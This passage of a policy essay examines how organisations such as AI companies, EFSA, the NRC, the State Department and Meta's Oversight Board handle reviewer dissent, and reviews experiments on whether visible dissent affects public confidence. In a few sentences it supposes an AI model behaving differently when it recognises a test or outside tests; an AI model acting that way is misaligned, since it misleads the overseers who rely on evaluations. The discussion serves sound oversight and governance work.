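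The choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion affects which mistakes a company makes. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of judging each premise correctly, independently of the others. If a model is safe, voting on the premises will approve it about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the conclusion. If its capabilities are limited but its safeguards would fail, voting on the premises will wrongly approve it about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. A company that is much more worried about releasing a dangerous model than delaying a safe one therefore has some reason to vote on the conclusion. It should choose the method before the reviewers answer, or executives who want to release the model could pick whichever method approves it.

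Signed dissents make the paradox visible, though they do not remove it. If the company called the model safe and let B and C publish their objections, readers would see two dissents and only one reviewer who agreed.

### Objections to minority reports

One objection Dang considers is that publishing disagreements will damage a group's cohesion. She thinks people exaggerate this danger, because without a minority report a dissenter may have to leave the group. Organisers of the Many Smiles Collaboration, the study of facial expressions and emotion, reported that their plan for publishing dissents reassured members that they would get credit for their work even if major disagreements remained.

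This is good evidence that people like having the option. It is weaker evidence about how colleagues get along after someone uses it, because nobody in Many Smiles published a dissent. Its members also worked in separate laboratories and did not depend on one another for their jobs. Reviewers at an AI company may have to work every day with the people they criticised, so Dang's reply is less convincing there.

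Another worry is that minority reports will make fringe views look respectable. Dang answers that a group whose members care about the truth and respond to reasons is unlikely to produce fringe reports, and that the group can work out together which dissents are legitimate. This reply has a serious weakness, because it could let the majority decide whether its critics should be published. A majority that has overlooked a danger might sincerely consider a warning about it unreasonable.

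Choosing well-qualified members doesn't solve the problem either. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, helped run an early antibody study in California and used it to argue against strict lockdowns. Other scientists strongly criticised the study, and in her essay Pamuk faults Ioannidis for lobbying the Trump administration with it before peer review. She also criticises the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against lockdowns, for mixing scientific claims with value judgments and not supplying the evidence for them. She still thinks these dissenters contributed to public debate by forcing other scientists to defend or rethink their positions.

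Miller (2021), in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, proposes three signs of inappropriate dissent: a politically illegitimate origin, an unfair distribution of the risks of error, and standards of evidence outside the accepted range. These are more precise than Dang's test, but someone still has to apply them. A company could instead require every dissent to cite its evidence and separate factual claims from value judgments. Someone outside the majority could check that a dissent meets these requirements without deciding who was right.

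Dang also responds to the fear that groups would produce too many minority reports. Her best evidence is a programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which convened expert panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013. A director of the office that ran the programme compared the panels to the Supreme Court, because they could publish minority opinions with the majority's statement. The panels produced more than 160 reports and only three minority reports.

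These figures suggest that allowing dissent need not lead to many dissents. But the NIH called its scheme the Consensus Development Program, so its panels knew the organisers hoped for agreement, and some members may have withheld objections that they would have published elsewhere. Dang acknowledges that scientists still feel strong pressure to agree, and that scientific groups might one day resemble the modern Supreme Court, where dissents are routine. The low numbers also count slightly against her proposal, since a reform that people use in one report out of fifty may not tell the public much. Its main benefit might be that majorities write more carefully because someone could dissent.

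The objection Dang takes most seriously is that special interests could capture minority reports and use them to delay action, as tobacco companies did with biased research. She argues that authors should sign both the majority and minority reports, since openness about who is involved can deter this. Signatures help readers look up an author's funding and past work. But they can also lend a weak argument its author's prestige, and industry campaigns have often relied on scientists with impressive credentials. Dang admits that signatures won't prevent capture altogether and that minority reporting may not suit a group that special interests already control.

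At an AI company, reviewers in the majority are more likely than dissenters to have a conflict of interest. If most of the reviewers work for the company and own its shares, a dissent may be the only part of a risk report that the company's commercial interests did not influence. That strengthens the case for letting reviewers publish dissents, and for disclosing the financial interests of everyone who signed the majority judgment or a dissent.

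### Minority opinions at European regulators

Some safety regulators already publish dissents. Members of the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines who disagree with a recommendation can sign a statement of their reasons, which the agency publishes with its assessment of the drug. The 2002 EU law that created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lets EFSA's scientific panels decide by majority but requires them to record minority opinions. EFSA must publish these with the panel's own opinion.

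In 2010 an EFSA panel reviewed bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. The panel kept the existing safety limit of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Some animal studies had reported harm at much lower doses, including effects on the brain and immune system, but the panel thought these studies had too many shortcomings to support a new limit. One member agreed, but published a minority opinion saying that the studies raised enough doubt that EFSA should call the existing limit temporary.

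A vote count would have been misleading here, because readers would probably have assumed that the one dissenting member wanted a different number. The minority opinion showed that the dispute was about how much confidence to place in the same number.

EFSA cut the limit to 4 micrograms in 2015 and made it temporary while it waited for a long-term study. In 2023 it cut the limit again, to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. The later panels had new studies and used different methods, so the dissent did not cause these changes. The changes don't prove that the dissent was right either, and Germany's federal risk assessment institute disputed the 2023 figure. But readers of the dissent learned in 2010 that the limit might not last. A reviewer at an AI company could similarly accept a "very low" rating for now but ask the company to withdraw it if the model gains new tools or starts to behave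 differently outside tests.

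## The case for limited disclosure

Advocates of limited disclosure want an organisation to record each dissent and answer it in writing. The organisation would then publish the dissent without a name, publish only a summary, or show it only to an overseer such as a board or regulator. These advocates accept much of the case for signed dissents, but think outsiders need the argument more than the name. Other researchers can check a reviewer's reasons without knowing whose they are.

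An overseer can also read evidence that the organisation has to keep secret. For example, a regulator could see the confidential test result behind a reviewer's disagreement, even if the public learns only that the reviewer disagreed.

### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gives its staff two formal ways to disagree. They can file a "non-concurrence" while a document is still a draft, or a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has settled its position. An NRC directive (2023) sets out the process for differing professional opinions.

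An employee or contractor normally raises the disagreement with managers first. If that fails, they file a form describing the agency's position, their own view and the likely consequences if the agency does not adopt it. An official who runs the programme checks that the dispute is eligible and may try to settle it informally. If an eligible dispute remains unsettled, the agency sets up a panel, usually of three people, including one member from a list the filer can supply. The chair cannot be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss, and the agency tries to exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer, investigates them and writes a report.

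The panel makes recommendations, but the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally decides the case and must give the filer written reasons. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the NRC's executive director or, in some offices, to the commissioners who run the agency.

This gives the filer a serious but not fully independent hearing, because someone whose office is under criticism usually makes the first decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* also notes that filers can nominate only one member of a panel of at least three, so they cannot secure a sympathetic majority. A panel of the filer's nominees would hardly be neutral either.

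When the case closes, the programme manager asks whether the filer wants managers to consider publishing the file. The filer can ask to have their name removed, but managers decide what to release. The file contains the original objection, the panel's report and the decision, so readers of a published case get the filer's own words and the agency's answer. If the filer prefers to keep the file private, someone may still obtain it through a freedom of information request.

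Staff can also hide their identity from most of the agency. They give an unsigned objection to a manager or the programme manager, who files it as a "surrogate" and passes messages between the author and the panel. The programme does not accept completely anonymous objections, so someone must know who the author is.

The process has often been slow. NRC records describe a dispute over how the agency was closing a safety question about debris that could block emergency cooling. An official referred the objection in October 2008, the panel reported in March 2009, and the executive director decided the appeal that November. The filer asked the NRC to publish the file in March 2010, 17 months after the referral. A company that took this long might have replaced the model in question before anyone outside read the dissent.

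Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency has cut its target time for differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff use the two formal routes for dissent at most about ten times a year, while the NRC makes thousands of decisions. Officials now rank each dispute by its importance to safety and spend less effort on those they consider minor. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, had recommended matching the response to the issue's safety significance.

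A faster answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to release an AI model. But ranking disputes by importance could defeat the purpose of a dissent channel when a dissenter complains that the organisation has underestimated a danger. An official who shares the majority's view may rank the complaint as minor for the same reason the majority rejected it.

Dissents at the NRC can also reach an overseer before a decision. If a document going to the commissioners has a related differing professional opinion, staff must attach the case file. They also report some non-concurrences. In a paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered "an alternative view" about which inspection findings count as more than minor. The commissioners approved changes to those criteria in March 2026 (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

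### What happens to people who use it

Many NRC staff who filed formal objections believed they had suffered for it. In a survey described in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), about three-quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed promotions. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before it made a decision.

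These figures come from a small group and record what people believed, so they do not prove retaliation. A study released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) describes an attempt to check such claims. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings in the period immediately after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the cause.

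Fear can discourage people even if managers never retaliate. In a 2015 survey of NRC staff, about 62% said they would be willing to use one of the formal processes. About 15% said they would not, and 82% of that group gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

It is harder to tell how often these objections make nuclear plants safer. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, reports wide agreement among interviewees that the agency would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. The review also warns that the number of filings is a poor measure of success. A drop could mean that managers have started to listen earlier or that staff have given up.

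Harrison writes that the US Food and Drug Administration improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible. This is one sign that secrecy may not be the best way to reassure staff. Employees who can see how an organisation treated earlier dissenters have a better basis for deciding whether to speak up.

### Reporting a disagreement and resolving it

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when leaks were increasing and its leaders thought staff had too few ways to object. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), an investigation for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how the channel worked at the time. Employees sent messages about foreign policy to the policy planning staff in the Secretary of State's office, who generally replied within 60 days. Employees could not appeal, and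 the department did not publish figures on the channel's use.

Staff have used the channel only about five to ten times a year, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. Department policy forbids retaliation, but some employees see using the channel as a last resort and think it marks the author as arrogant or unable to persuade colleagues in the normal way.

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach call this a reporting mechanism, because its main purpose is to make leaders aware of a dissent. The NRC has a resolution mechanism, through which it investigates the disagreement and reaches a conclusion.

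A reply from the State Department may not address the argument. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq, remembered hearing that someone had raised his memo at the National Security Council, but he could not recall a formal reply. Much later, policy planning staff told him informally that the memo had merit, but not enough to change course. Elzar Camper had somewhat more success in 2017 with proposals for vetting visa applicants. Department leaders didn't engage with his main concerns, but the diplomatic security bureau used some of his recommendations in meetings with White House officials.

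The channel is supposed to be private, but a 2016 memo criticising policy on Syria leaked to the press. Secretary of State John Kerry then met several of the diplomats who wrote it. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse. After the Taliban took over, a House committee demanded the message, and in 2023 the department let lawmakers read a copy with the signatures blacked out. The lawmakers could then compare the warning with what the government did, though it was too late to act on it.

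Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applies this distinction to a scenario in which the US government takes control of developing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. The technical staff would probably notice a danger first, so she proposes a dissent channel open to employees and contractors.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to resolve disagreements as well as report them. A panel modelled on the NRC's would examine each technical objection, perhaps with members of the project's internal audit team. A surrogate could represent a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. She also recommends changing the law, because it is unclear whether existing whistleblower protections cover dissent channels. Contractors currently have to show a "substantial and specific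 danger", which may be hard when experts disagree about the risks of AI. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

If the reviewer who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% used a reporting channel, the chief executive would read the memo but would not have to act on it. In a resolution channel, a panel would have to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and someone in authority would have to respond to the panel's findings.

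Hastings-Woodhouse describes resolution as an attempt to reach consensus, but the NRC's process can end without consensus. An office head can reject the objection, and the filer must continue the assigned work even if they still disagree. An organisation that marks such a case "resolved" should also record whether the dissenter accepted the decision. Otherwise an overseer might assume the disagreement had ended.

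### Minority views at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions about posts on its social networks, publishes disagreement without naming the dissenters. In a standard case, a panel of five members decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus, and a majority of the whole board must approve the draft. The published decision can explain what "a minority" thought, but it does not identify who sat on the panel. Meta must follow the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law.

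In 2021, the Oversight Board considered a Dutch video in which a child met adults wearing blackface as Zwarte Piet, a traditional character. The majority upheld Facebook's removal of the video because they thought such images contributed to discrimination against black people. The minority saw too little evidence linking this post to that harm. Readers can follow the dispute without knowing who took each side, but they cannot tell from the phrase "a minority" how many members disagreed.

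Members serve three-year terms that the board's trustees can renew, so anonymity may protect them much as it protects judges at the EU Court of Justice. Anonymity also makes it harder for governments or angry users to single someone out. But the minority's argument appears in a text that the majority has to approve. Readers can't be sure that the dissenters would have chosen the same words, whereas a published NRC file contains the objection as its author wrote it.

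### Publishing leanings as a count

All three arrangements can hide who dissented. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies what happens if experts sign their conclusions but the public does not learn which of them had a reason to favour one answer. For example, an expert might lean towards calling a product safe because the manufacturer has paid them in the past.

In their mathematical model, each expert must report one of two answers, such as "safe" or "dangerous", which are equally likely to be true. Each expert receives private evidence that points to the true answer more often than not. Some experts interpret evidence better than others, but nobody knows which ones, including the experts themselves. Each expert is also equally likely to lean towards either answer, and is personally worse off for reporting the other one.

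The experts submit sealed reports under their own names, without discussing them. An auditor who knows their leanings then publishes a list of who leans which way, only the number on each side, or nothing. The experts know in advance which it will be. Eventually the public learns the truth and judges each expert's ability. Experts want a good reputation, so they weigh how much they expect honest reporting to help their reputation against how much it could harm it.

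Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that the public learns as much about the truth from the count as from the full list, provided the experts report the same way under both rules. Suppose each expert's evidence is right 70% of the time, and experts follow it half the time when it contradicts their leaning. An expert who leans towards "safe" will then report "safe" 85% of the time if the product is safe and 65% of the time if it is dangerous. An expert who leans towards "dangerous" will report "dangerous" 85% of the time if the product is dangerous and 65% of the time if it is safe.

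Experts A and B report "safe", C reports "dangerous", and the auditor announces that exactly one of the three leans towards "dangerous". The table gives the probability of these reports if that expert is A, B or C.

| Who leans towards "dangerous" | If the product is safe | If it is dangerous | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 4.5% | 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 3.4% | 1.31 |
| B | 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.15 = 4.5% | 0.65 × 0.15 × 0.35 = 3.4% | 1.31 |
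| C | 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.65 = 47.0% | 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.85 = 35.9% | 1.31 |

The reports are 1.31 times as likely if the product is safe as if it is dangerous, whichever expert is the odd one out. A reader should therefore put the chance that it is safe at 57%, and learning that expert's name would not change this. The number of experts who leaned each way does matter. If all three had leaned towards "safe", the same reports would imply only a 42% chance that the product was safe, because one expert would have gone against their own leaning to call it dangerous. A reader who knew nothing about the leanings would put the chance at 60%.

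The rules have different effects on honesty. Lukyanov and Salakhov calculate how much reputation an expert can expect to gain by reporting evidence against their leaning. In a very large panel where almost everyone follows their leaning, this gain is four times as large under secrecy as under the full list, and five times as large under the count as under the full list.

The full list gives the weakest incentive because it gives experts an excuse. If people know that a company has paid an expert, they expect that expert to call its product safe, so they conclude little about the expert's ability if the report turns out to be wrong. Secrecy removes this excuse, and so does the count when the panel is large. The public can also use the count to estimate how many "safe" reports to expect from leanings alone, so an unexpected "dangerous" report stands out.

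The count is less effective in small panels. For five experts, the formula gives it a value of about 3.1 on the same scale, compared with 4 for secrecy and 1 for the full list. The count overtakes secrecy only in panels of ten or more. A company with five reviewers would have to choose between giving readers more information and giving reviewers a stronger incentive to be honest.

Under some conditions in the model, every expert simply repeats their leaning under both secrecy and the full list, while a large enough panel that publishes the count can sustain some honest reports. Lukyanov and Salakhov do not show that it always will, because every expert repeating their leaning is also a possible outcome when the count is published.

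The model provides poor support for unnamed dissent because its experts are motivated by reputation, which they can earn only by signing their reports. It also assumes that an unwelcome report harms the expert equally under every disclosure rule, so it can't show whether anonymity protects people from retaliation. It further assumes that experts never talk to one another, cannot stay silent and do not care how their advice is used.

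AI companies would have trouble meeting several of its other conditions. Readers already know which reviewers work for the company, so an auditor could not keep that source of bias secret. Leanings within a company may not be evenly split, in which case the count and the list would still be equivalent, but the 1:4:5 ratio might not hold. Companies would also struggle to establish who was right about a small risk, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't refute an estimate of 5%. Lukyanov and Salakhov find that the count can still give experts some incentive when the truth never comes out, but they do not prove that this incentive would be enough to produce honest reports.

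One practical idea from the model is that a company could publish each reviewer's signed estimate and state how many reviewers had a particular financial interest, without saying which ones. That would work only if outsiders could not easily find out which reviewers had the interest.

### Judging an argument without its author

The NRC tells its panels to ignore a filer's qualifications and possible motives. This is sensible when the panel can inspect the evidence and interview people. Most readers of a risk report can do neither, so they have more reason to consider who is giving the warning.

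Suppose readers think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Two reviewers each object to 80% of dangerous models, but one also objects to 10% of safe models and the other to 60%. An objection from the more selective reviewer should raise the readers' estimate to 47%, and one from the other only to 13%. If the objection is unsigned and could equally well have come from either, the estimate should be 20%. Anonymity then makes readers take the selective reviewer's warning much less seriously than they should.

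A company could provide some of this information without naming the dissenter. It might state that the dissenter ran the relevant tests, or call the same person "Reviewer C" in every report so that readers could compare that person's judgments over time. But each detail would make the reviewer easier to identify, and if Reviewer C were identified in one report, readers would also know who had written all of Reviewer C's earlier dissents.

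### Anonymity in a small team

Removing a dissenter's name from the public version may not hide their identity from colleagues. If one of five reviewers dissents, each of the other four knows that it was one of four people. If the objection is about how models recognise tests, only one of those four may be a plausible author. Colleagues may also remember who made the same argument in a meeting.

When the NRC released its study of reprisal in 2018, it had to withhold some of the best evidence about how it treated dissenters in order to protect them. It removed the survey response rates and answers of people who had used the two formal processes, because there were so few of them and published case files might already have revealed their names.

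A larger company could publish a single summary of dissents from several reviews, which would make each author harder to identify. But readers would struggle to connect an objection with the model it concerned, and might receive it too late. The company could instead give the full signed dissent to an overseer and publish only the argument. Anthropic's board already receives internal feedback on risk reports, though usually after executives have made their decisions. An overseer who received the dissent earlier could question its author and delay a release, but the public would have to trust the overseer to do so.

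## Whether visible dissent weakens public confidence

Experiments have found little evidence that people reject a court's decision when they learn that its judges disagreed, but people often find expert advice less persuasive when the panel giving it is divided. Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, wrote in 1958 that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority depends. Salamone (2014), in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*, quotes Hand and other judges who shared this worry, and notes that researchers had rarely tested it.

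Confidence can mean agreeing with a decision, trusting the body that made it, or having an accurate idea of the risk. Someone who reads that an AI company's reviewers split three to two might agree less with their finding, trust the company more for admitting the split, and estimate the danger more accurately. Researchers who study courts usually measure a fourth meaning, which they call acceptance, or whether people think a ruling should stand even if they dislike it.

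### Divided courts

In 2005 the political scientists Gibson, Caldeira and Spence asked a random sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute over Florida's ballots from the 2000 presidential election. Some participants read that almost every judge had agreed, and others read that the judges had split along party lines. The split made little difference to whether people accepted the outcome.

Zink, Spriggs and Scott doubted this result, because strong feelings about that election might have hidden any effect of the vote. In 2009 they gave students mock newspaper reports of Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. Each report described the court as unanimous or narrowly divided, and as following or overturning an earlier decision. The students said whether they agreed with the ruling and whether they accepted it as final. Unanimity increased support on all three issues.

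Later researchers describe the 2009 result differently. Salamone (2011) reports in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* that unanimity helped only among students who already favoured the ruling. Bentsen (2019) reports in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* that it helped among opponents too. The difference matters because judges who suppress a dissent usually hope to win over opponents. Salamone also objects that the students all studied politics at one university, and that their reaction to the vote might have depended on what they read about the earlier decision.

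To isolate the effect of the vote, Salamone surveyed 600 Americans online about three invented Supreme Court rulings, on same-sex unions, employers reading texts on company phones, and whether people must try mediation before suing over a contract. He randomly told participants that the vote was 9–0, 8–1 or 5–4, or told them nothing about it. He also randomly varied the court's decision, so that each ruling pleased some people and annoyed others. The table shows how many participants accepted a ruling that went against the view they had given earlier.

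| Ruling | No vote given | 9–0 | 8–1 | 5–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | 28% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Employee privacy | 32% | 41% | 45% | 46% |
| Contract disputes | 29% | 46% | 46% | 38% |

The vote made no clear difference on same-sex unions, where most people already had strong opinions. On contracts, opponents were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a 9–0 or 8–1 ruling than one with no stated vote, a gap that chance would not easily explain. On privacy, they seemed to prefer a divided court, but each group had only 57 to 73 people and the differences could have been due to chance.

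Salamone then reweighted the participants so that the groups were similar in age, politics and other respects. After reweighting, the gap on privacy between a divided court and no stated vote grew from about 14 points to 30 and became statistically significant. He concluded that dissent can reassure the losing side that the court heard its argument. The conclusion is plausible, but an estimate that doubles after an adjustment isn't firm. Salamone also made 36 comparisons before the adjustment and found three significant results. At the standard 5% threshold, about two would be significant by chance even if the vote never mattered.

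He found no effect of division in a similar experiment on lower federal courts. ABA Journal's *Is the public more accepting of unanimous SCOTUS opinions?* describes another of his experiments about a real 2005 ruling that let a city take private property for a developer. Participants disliked the ruling at about the same rate whether they read that it was unanimous, had one dissenter or was decided 5–4.

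Bentsen ran the first such experiment outside the United States, with 1,085 members of a representative Norwegian panel. Participants considered hypothetical Supreme Court decisions on whether the children of illegal immigrants could stay if their parents were deported, whether employers could read messages on work phones, and whether quarrelling neighbours must try mediation. One group was told that the court was unanimous, another that it had split 3–2, and a third was told nothing about the vote. Participants then rated how acceptable each decision was.

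Norwegians were nine percentage points more likely to accept the asylum decision if they read about the 3–2 split than if they read nothing about the vote. Reading about the split also raised acceptance of the other two decisions by about four points, though these differences could have been due to chance. Bentsen found no sign that dissent did harm, and the effect of dissent did not clearly differ between supporters and opponents of a decision.

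Unanimity also raised acceptance of the asylum decision, by five points, and the four-point gap between the unanimous and divided votes is too small to rule out chance, so the result does not show that Norwegians preferred a divided court. Bentsen thinks the 3–2 vote suggested a fair procedure, but respondents were asked only how acceptable each decision was, so the study did not test this explanation directly. Alternatively, stating any vote may make a ruling look more like the result of a proper process. In Salamone's study, people who disagreed with rulings on privacy and contracts also accepted them more often when they read the vote, whether it was divided or unanimous.

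Judges deciding whether to suppress a dissent for the sake of unity should compare a unanimous decision with a divided one. An organisation that already has a dissenter, and must decide whether to disclose the dissent, should compare a divided decision with one that doesn't report the vote. Neither Salamone's American experiments nor Bentsen's Norwegian one offers much reason to hide the split.

The studies by Salamone and Bentsen are weaker evidence about trust in the institution, because both measured respect for the Supreme Court before participants read about the decisions and so could not show whether dissent changed it. The respect participants already had certainly affected their answers. Among Norwegians who opposed the asylum decision, acceptance was almost 50% higher in the group that respected the court most than in the group that respected it least. Norway's court had been publishing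 individual opinions since 1863, after resisting for four decades partly because it feared for its reputation. About one decision in five now includes a dissent, and people who are used to dissent may react more calmly than people who see it for the first time.

### Expert panels and scientific advice

A safety panel is more like a group of health experts than like a court. In *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive*, Votruba and Kwan (2015) told 224 American students that ten health experts had voted on advice to drink fewer sugary drinks. Half the students read that all ten experts had supported the advice, and the other half read that six had.

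The students rated the advice 4.33 out of 7 for persuasiveness when the experts were unanimous and 3.93 when they split. The vote explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Students also thought the unanimous panel was more cohesive, which seemed to account for most of the effect. This is slightly worrying because a panel can also look cohesive when its members are afraid to object.

In a second experiment, Votruba and Kwan asked 287 people online about an imaginary state legislature that had voted to join an optional part of the Affordable Care Act, a health law that Democrats mostly supported and Republicans mostly opposed. When participants knew that the ten legislators were five Democrats and five Republicans, they viewed the programme more favourably after a 9–1 vote (5.12 on a seven-point scale) than after a 6–4 vote (4.41). When they knew nothing about the legislators' parties,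 the ratings were 4.36 after the 9–1 vote and 4.62 after the 6–4 vote, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants who didn't know the legislators' parties guessed them from the vote. On average they thought there were about seven Democrats in the legislature that voted 9–1, but fewer than six in the one that voted 6–4. They apparently took the larger majority as a sign of a one-sided group. The result suggests that agreement persuades people more when they believe the group could have disagreed, though it may not hold for the country as a whole because only 12% of the participants were Republicans.

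The effect of a split may also depend on what people think caused it. *Beyond the Myth of Legality?* reports experiments in Norway and Portugal in which describing judges as partisan made their decisions seem less fair and less acceptable. Decisions seemed no less fair or acceptable when judges were described as pursuing policy goals than when they were described as simply applying the law. A three-to-two vote might therefore weaken public confidence more if readers think it divided a company's safety staff from its sales staff than if they think the evidence was hard to interpret.

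Research on environmental science gives more support to those who fear dissent. *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a US survey experiment in which even modest disagreement among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. The experiment measured support for action, which can fall because people now think the danger is smaller, trust scientists less, or want to wait for better evidence.

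*A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) distinguishes disagreement among experts from other kinds of uncertainty, such as an error range around a number. In the experiments it reviewed, disagreement tended to have negative effects on the audience, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. A company could therefore expect different reactions to "we put the risk between 0.1% and 5%" and "our reviewers disagree about the risk", even if both statements summarised the same five estimates. The first wording might protect the company's reputation better, but it would mislead readers who took the range for a margin of error that all the reviewers accepted.

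Educated non-experts don't necessarily think disagreement discredits a field. In the climate survey by Beebe and colleagues, students and graduates leaned slightly towards agreeing that two equally well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data, averaging 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for climate scientists. Asked whether persistent disagreement might mean that scientists' methods were unreliable, the students and graduates averaged 4.0, the midpoint. The survey measured general opinions, so it can't show how the same people would react to a particular dissent.

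### Newspapers and governments

Most people never read a court's opinion, so they may learn of dissent mainly through news coverage. Zilis (2017), in *The Political Consequences of Supreme Court Consensus*, examined coverage of prominent US rulings from 1981 to 2007 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Washington Times*. After adjusting for differences between cases, he estimated that 79% of the coverage of a unanimous ruling would be favourable, compared with 58% for a 5–4 ruling.

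Journalists also quoted the majority less when the court split. Zilis estimated that someone who read all the coverage of a typical prominent case would see about 448 words from the majority's opinion if the ruling was unanimous, but 168 if four justices dissented. In a separate study of newspapers, Salamone also found that narrower majorities attracted more critical coverage.

Zilis tested whether tone matters by giving people one of two nearly identical articles about a real free-speech ruling. One mentioned supporters who praised the ruling, and the other mentioned opponents who criticised it. People who read about the praise supported the ruling significantly more, and he found the same pattern in experiments on several other issues.

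These results show how dissent could harm confidence even though reporting the vote count alone did little damage in the survey experiments. But Zilis varied the tone of an article, not the vote, so he did not test the full path from a judge's dissent, through news coverage, to a reader's opinion. His adjustments may also have missed some factors that make a case both divisive and unpopular. Still, if a company publishes a dissent, many people will probably read about it in an article that gives the majority's reasons only a sentence or two.

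Some of the strongest evidence for speaking with one voice comes from how governments respond to court rulings. Naurin's *The dilemma of dissent* describes a study, conducted with Øyvind Stiansen, of the European and Inter-American human rights courts, which depend on governments to carry out their judgments. Governments were significantly less likely to comply when judges had published a dissent. Naurin thinks expert committees face the same danger, since they will struggle to convince outsiders if they can't convince their own members.

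The study has the advantage of measuring real behaviour, but the dissents were not randomly assigned. Judges probably dissent more often when the law is unclear or the required change is controversial, and governments may resist those judgments anyway. A government that had already decided not to comply might also use a dissent as an excuse. Compliance is also not evidence of whether the court was right.

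### When less confidence is an improvement

A fall in confidence is harmful only if people had good reason for the confidence they lost. In the five-reviewer example, a reader who learned about the minority view might move from the median estimate of 0.2% to the mean of 1.3%. That reader would be less confident in the model's safety, but better informed if the mean is the better summary. A reader who jumped to 5% would have overreacted.

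None of the above experiments on divided bodies measured whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. The court experiments could hardly have done so, because there is no agreed right answer to whether a child should be allowed to stay in Norway. For a safety judgment, accuracy is the most important of the three outcomes.

A simple calculation shows what to expect from readers who respond sensibly. Suppose a company's reviewers call a model safe in every report and agree unanimously in three reports out of four. They are right 99% of the time when they agree and 85% of the time when someone dissents. A reader who knows these rates, but sees only the word "safe", should be

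(0.75 × 99%) + (0.25 × 85%) = 95.5%

confident that the model is safe. If the company then starts to disclose dissent, the reader's confidence should fall by 10.5 points when there is one and rise by 3.5 points when there isn't. Since unanimous reports are three times as common, the rises and falls cancel out, and average confidence stays at 95.5%.

Disclosing dissent reduces confidence in particular reports, but it need not reduce average confidence, because confidence can rise in reports that readers know were unanimous. If the average did fall after a company adopted such a policy, readers might have been overreacting to dissent, or they might previously have overestimated how often the reviewers agreed. In the second case, the company would have lost only confidence that it had not earned. Readers will find it harder to tell which reports were unanimous if the company publishes dissents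 but never mentions unanimity.

People can also underreact to a split among experts. Suppose ten experts each have a 70% chance of being right, judge independently, and consider a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. The claim has an 84% chance of being true if they support it six to four, and a more than 99.9% chance if all ten support it. Health experts read the same studies and share many assumptions, so the real difference would be much smaller. Still, the 0.4-point drop in Votruba and Kwan's experiment is not evidence that the students overreacted.

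Salamone recounts that in 1928 Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice of the United States, accepted that dissent weakened a judgment's force and that genuine unanimity increased public confidence. But Hughes thought unanimity that concealed strong disagreements was undesirable in a final court, whatever the public thought at the time.

### Dissent that comes out later

Advocates of disclosure often argue that an organisation will lose more trust if people later discover a dissent it concealed than if it had disclosed the dissent itself. None of the experiments on dissent described above tested this, because participants either read about the split at the same time as the decision or never read about it.

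Experiments on a related tactic, "stealing thunder", suggest that the argument may be right. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, staged mock trials in which either one side's own lawyer or the opponent revealed damaging information about that side. The information did less damage when the side's own lawyer revealed it first, apparently because this made the lawyer more credible. But a lawyer who reveals a client's past admits something plainly bad, whereas dissent may show that a panel did its job. A mock trial also lasts for one sitting, while a company might benefit from concealment for years.

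Real cases don't settle the question either. People often learn about a hidden dissent because the majority's judgment turned out to be wrong, as with the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons. It's then hard to tell whether the error or the disagreement did more to damage public confidence.

A better experiment would give three groups the same finding. One group would read at once that the reviewers had split 3–2. The other two would read a unified judgment and learn about the split a week later, one from the company and the other from a journalist. Researchers could separate the effects of the dissent, the delay and exposure by a journalist. They could also repeat the experiment with findings that turned out to be right.

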